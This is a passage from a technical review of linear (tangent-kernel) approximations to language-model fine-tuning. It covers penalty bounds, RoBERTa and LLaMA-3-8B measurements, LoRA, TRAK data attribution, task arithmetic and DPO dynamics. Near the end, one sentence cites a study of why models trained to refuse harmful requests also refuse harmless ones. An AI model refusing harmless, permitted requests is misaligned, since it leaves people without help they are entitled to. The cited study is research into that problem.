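Without the penalty this bound grows in proportion to $t$. With it, the distance never exceeds $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,E/\lambda$.

Their bound on the gap between the outputs of the tuned model and the linearised one is

$$2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2E\,\Big(\frac{4\,\mathrm{Lip}(\nabla f)\,E}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

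This bound grows with $t$ and does not vanish as $\lambda$ grows. The table shows both bounds at $t = 1$ with all the other constants set to 1.

| $\lambda$ | Distance moved, at most | Gap in outputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.06 |

The gap bound tends to 2, which is no better than the bound of $2E = 2$ that already holds because neither model's error can grow. The "+1" in the formula prevents a better result, and it appears because the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty. A very strong penalty holds the tuned model still while the linearised model keeps fitting the labels, so the two must separate.

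If both models had the same penalty, each output would stay within $2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2E/\lambda$ of its starting value, so the two outputs would differ by at most twice that. This bound vanishes as $\lambda$ grows, but only because neither model learns anything. Support for the method therefore has to come from experiments that find a penalty strong enough to keep the model nearly linear but weak enough to let it learn.

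Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with several values of $\lambda$ on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to classify sentences as grammatical or not. They used the cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam, neither of which the theorems cover, and switched the penalty off whenever it would have raised the training loss.

| Task | $\lambda$ | Distance moved | Gap in outputs | Accuracy (%) |
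|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 |

A penalty of up to 10 hardly affected accuracy, but a penalty of 50 lowered it by 2 points on SST-2 and 5 on CoLA. The penalty reduced the distance moved much more than it reduced the gap. On SST-2, $\lambda = 10$ cut the distance by 87% and the gap by only 17%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the gap was larger than with no penalty. The results don't include how far the outputs moved in total, so it is hard to say whether a gap of 1.7 is small.

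### Low-rank adaptation and the kernel's spectrum

These runs used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains an added product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to explain why training so few parameters can be enough. Suppose $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero. If $G$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $W$, then the gradient with respect to $A$ is $B^\top G$, a random projection of $G$, and the gradient with respect to $B$ is zero. Random projections to enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. The two methods should therefore train similarly when fine-tuning follows its kernel, and they performed similarly in tests with prompts.

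A rank of 8 is low for this argument. If $G$ has rank one, the relative error in its squared length is typically $\sqrt{2/8}$, or 50%. But each adapted matrix has its own random $B$, so the errors partly average out. With 24 matrices that contribute equally, the relative error in the total falls to about 10%.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use the LoRA kernel to predict results before training. They compute the kernel's condition number from 32 training examples, as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after adding 0.0001 to both. This is much faster than training, taking 245 seconds on Yelp reviews, where fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. The table gives results for LoRA applied only to the attention key weights in three layers.

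| Task | Condition number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3 |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 39 | 88.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | 9.6 | 89.5 |

Accuracy rises as the condition number falls, but this comparison covers only four tasks, which differ in many other ways. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to adapt, one of the decisions it is meant to guide. On IMDb, four choices of layers and weights had condition numbers from 9.6 to 5,899, yet accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues reply that the added constant should change with the kind and number of trained weights, so only runs with the same kind and number are comparable.

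Their theorem doesn't explain the trend across tasks either. It bounds the training loss from above using the smallest eigenvalue and from below using the largest. The smallest eigenvalue was almost zero in practice, which makes the upper bound nearly trivial. A larger top eigenvalue lowers the lower bound, so the bounds don't imply that tasks with a larger top eigenvalue should have a higher loss.

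### Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B

Most of this evidence comes from RoBERTa-base, which is small by current standards. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) reports measurements on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion weights. During fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no group of weights changed by more than 1.1% of its original size.

They also computed the cosine between kernel matrices before and after fine-tuning, because even small changes in the weights can change the kernel. On BoolQ the cosine was above 0.95 at every layer and text position they tested, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. Nearly all of the change came in the first of four epochs.

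Kernels with cosines this high can still differ considerably. Even after the best rescaling, two matrices with a cosine of 0.95 differ by 31% of their size, and two with a cosine of 0.92 differ by 39%. The kernel also appears to be the inner product of the model's hidden states rather than the full tangent kernel, so it would describe training only a linear output layer. Kowsher and Chen themselves conclude that the kernel changes early in training, and they treat the theory as a guide to design.

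One use of the linear approximation is to save memory by computing gradients through only some of the positions in a text. For models that read from left to right, the theory favours the last positions. With a suitable number of positions, this method matched or beat training through the whole text in seven of eight comparisons. On questions about images, computing gradients through only the last 300 positions cut memory from 168 to 140 gigabytes and raised accuracy from 72.8% to 73.9%. These results are only indirect evidence that fine-tuning is linear.

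### Tracing an output to training examples

Data attribution estimates how each training example affected a given output. The direct method retrains the model many times on different subsets of the data, which usually takes too much compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the retraining with a linearised model.

They take the Taylor expansion around the final trained weights, not the initial ones. With the tangent features held fixed, fitting the model becomes logistic regression, a convex problem for which statisticians have a standard formula for the effect of removing one example. Park and colleagues project the features to a much shorter list $\phi$ with a random matrix and simplify the formula. The score of training example $i$ for an output at $z$ is

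$$\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected features of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. An example scores highly if its features resemble those of $z$ and the model has not already fitted it with confidence. The method then averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero.

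To test the scores, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each. They predicted each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its half, and checked whether the predictions ranked the halves correctly. They did this for image classifiers and for BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned on QNLI. TRAK ranked the halves about as well as the best method based on retraining, using on average less than a hundredth of the computation.

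This validation is more direct than for most uses of linearisation, because it compares predictions with retrained models. But it tests only the order of the outputs, not their size. No theorem guarantees that the expansion holds for a change as large as removing half of the data. QNLI is also one of the tasks on which Malladi and colleagues found no consistent kernel behaviour, although they used another model and far fewer examples. TRAK may work there because it takes its features from the end of training, after the model has learned them.

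### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned changes

The difference between a model's fine-tuned and pretrained weights is called a task vector. In task arithmetic, one adds the task vectors of several tasks to the same pretrained model to combine their skills, or subtracts one to remove a skill. In the linearised model, the effects on the output add exactly:

$$f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\tau_1+\tau_2).$$

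In a nonlinear model, the weight changes from different tasks also interact. If $f = aw$ starts at $a = w = 1$, and one task raises $a$ to 1.5 while another raises $w$ to 1.5, each change alone adds 0.5 to the output. Together they add 1.25 instead of 1.

Task vectors can interfere even when their effects add, because the first task's vector may still change outputs on the second task's inputs. Under kernel regression, this change is a weighted sum of the kernel values between those inputs and the first task's training examples, so it is small if those values are close to zero.

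Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard proposed in 2023 to fine-tune the linearised model itself before adding task vectors. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tasks that arrive one after another. The method trains a linearised version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on each task and then merges the new weights into the old ones. On the first two tasks of a car-recognition data set, models along the line between the two sets of weights performed better after linearised training than after normal training. The complete method was competitive with others on standard benchmarks. Those results do not isolate the effect of linearity, because the method also includes a new merging rule and a later correction.

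No coupling is needed when the linearised model itself is trained. The approximation error returns if the merged weights are used in the original network, and the linearised model may learn each task less well to begin with.

### The loss surface of LoRA

If the output is linear in the weight matrix $W$, a convex loss is also convex in the added product $BA$, but not jointly convex in $B$ and $A$. For example, with a single weight and a target change of 1, the loss $\tfrac12(ba-1)^2$ has zero gradient at $b = a = 0$. This point is a saddle, not a local minimum, because increasing both numbers slightly lowers the loss.

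In 2024 Jang, Lee and Ryu proved that LoRA training in the kernel regime has no local minima worse than the global one if the rank is high enough. The proof assumes linearity, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that it does not determine when fine-tuning satisfies this assumption.

### How one update changes other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use linearity over a single step. Suppose that a model trains on the input $x$ with the correct next word $y$. Let $\pi$ be the softmax probabilities that it gives to each word. After a step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities at another input $x'$ change by about

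$$-\eta\,\big(I-\mathbf{1}\pi(x')^\top\big)\,K(x',x)\,\big(\pi(x)-e_y\big),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the word $y$ and 0 for every other word. The last factor is the error at $x$. The tangent kernel carries it over to $x'$, and the first factor accounts for the probabilities at $x'$ having to add up to 1. The neglected terms are of order $\eta^2$, so the formula holds for any smooth network if the step is small, whether or not training is lazy.

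Predicting the effect of many steps also requires the relative influence of one example on others to remain roughly stable, though the kernel itself can change. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed this for the fine-tuning of language models.

They use the formula to suggest why some hallucinations occur. Training on the answer to one question also raises the probability of its phrases in answers to similar questions, where they may be false. They also describe a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. If DPO runs for too long, even the preferred responses can become less likely.

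For example, suppose that three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that training pushes down only the third. One gradient step of size 1, taken directly on the outputs before the softmax, changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second response also loses probability, because most of the probability removed from the third goes to the response that was already the most likely. If the second response is the preferred one, this loss can outweigh the direct push to raise its probability.

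*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study why models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. The analysis covers only the first word of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

### A check before relying on a linearised prediction

Fine-tuning the model once on a small sample, with the intended prompt, optimiser and step size, is a useful check on the linear approximation. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the weights, the predicted change in the output on a held-out input $x$ is $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta$, which can be compared with the true change. This requires one directional derivative per input and no kernel matrix. In the model $f = aw$ with both weights starting at 1, the prediction is off by 17% when training raises $aw$ to 2, but by only 0.5% when training raises it to 1.02.

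If the error is small, the next step is to train the linearised model from the same weights and compare its outputs with the network's, as in the earlier tests. The last test should use the quantity that matters in the application. For data attribution, this means retraining without a few of the highest-scoring examples. For task arithmetic, it means measuring accuracy on every task after adding the task vectors. For choosing LoRA layers, it means fine-tuning with a few of the candidate sets to the end.
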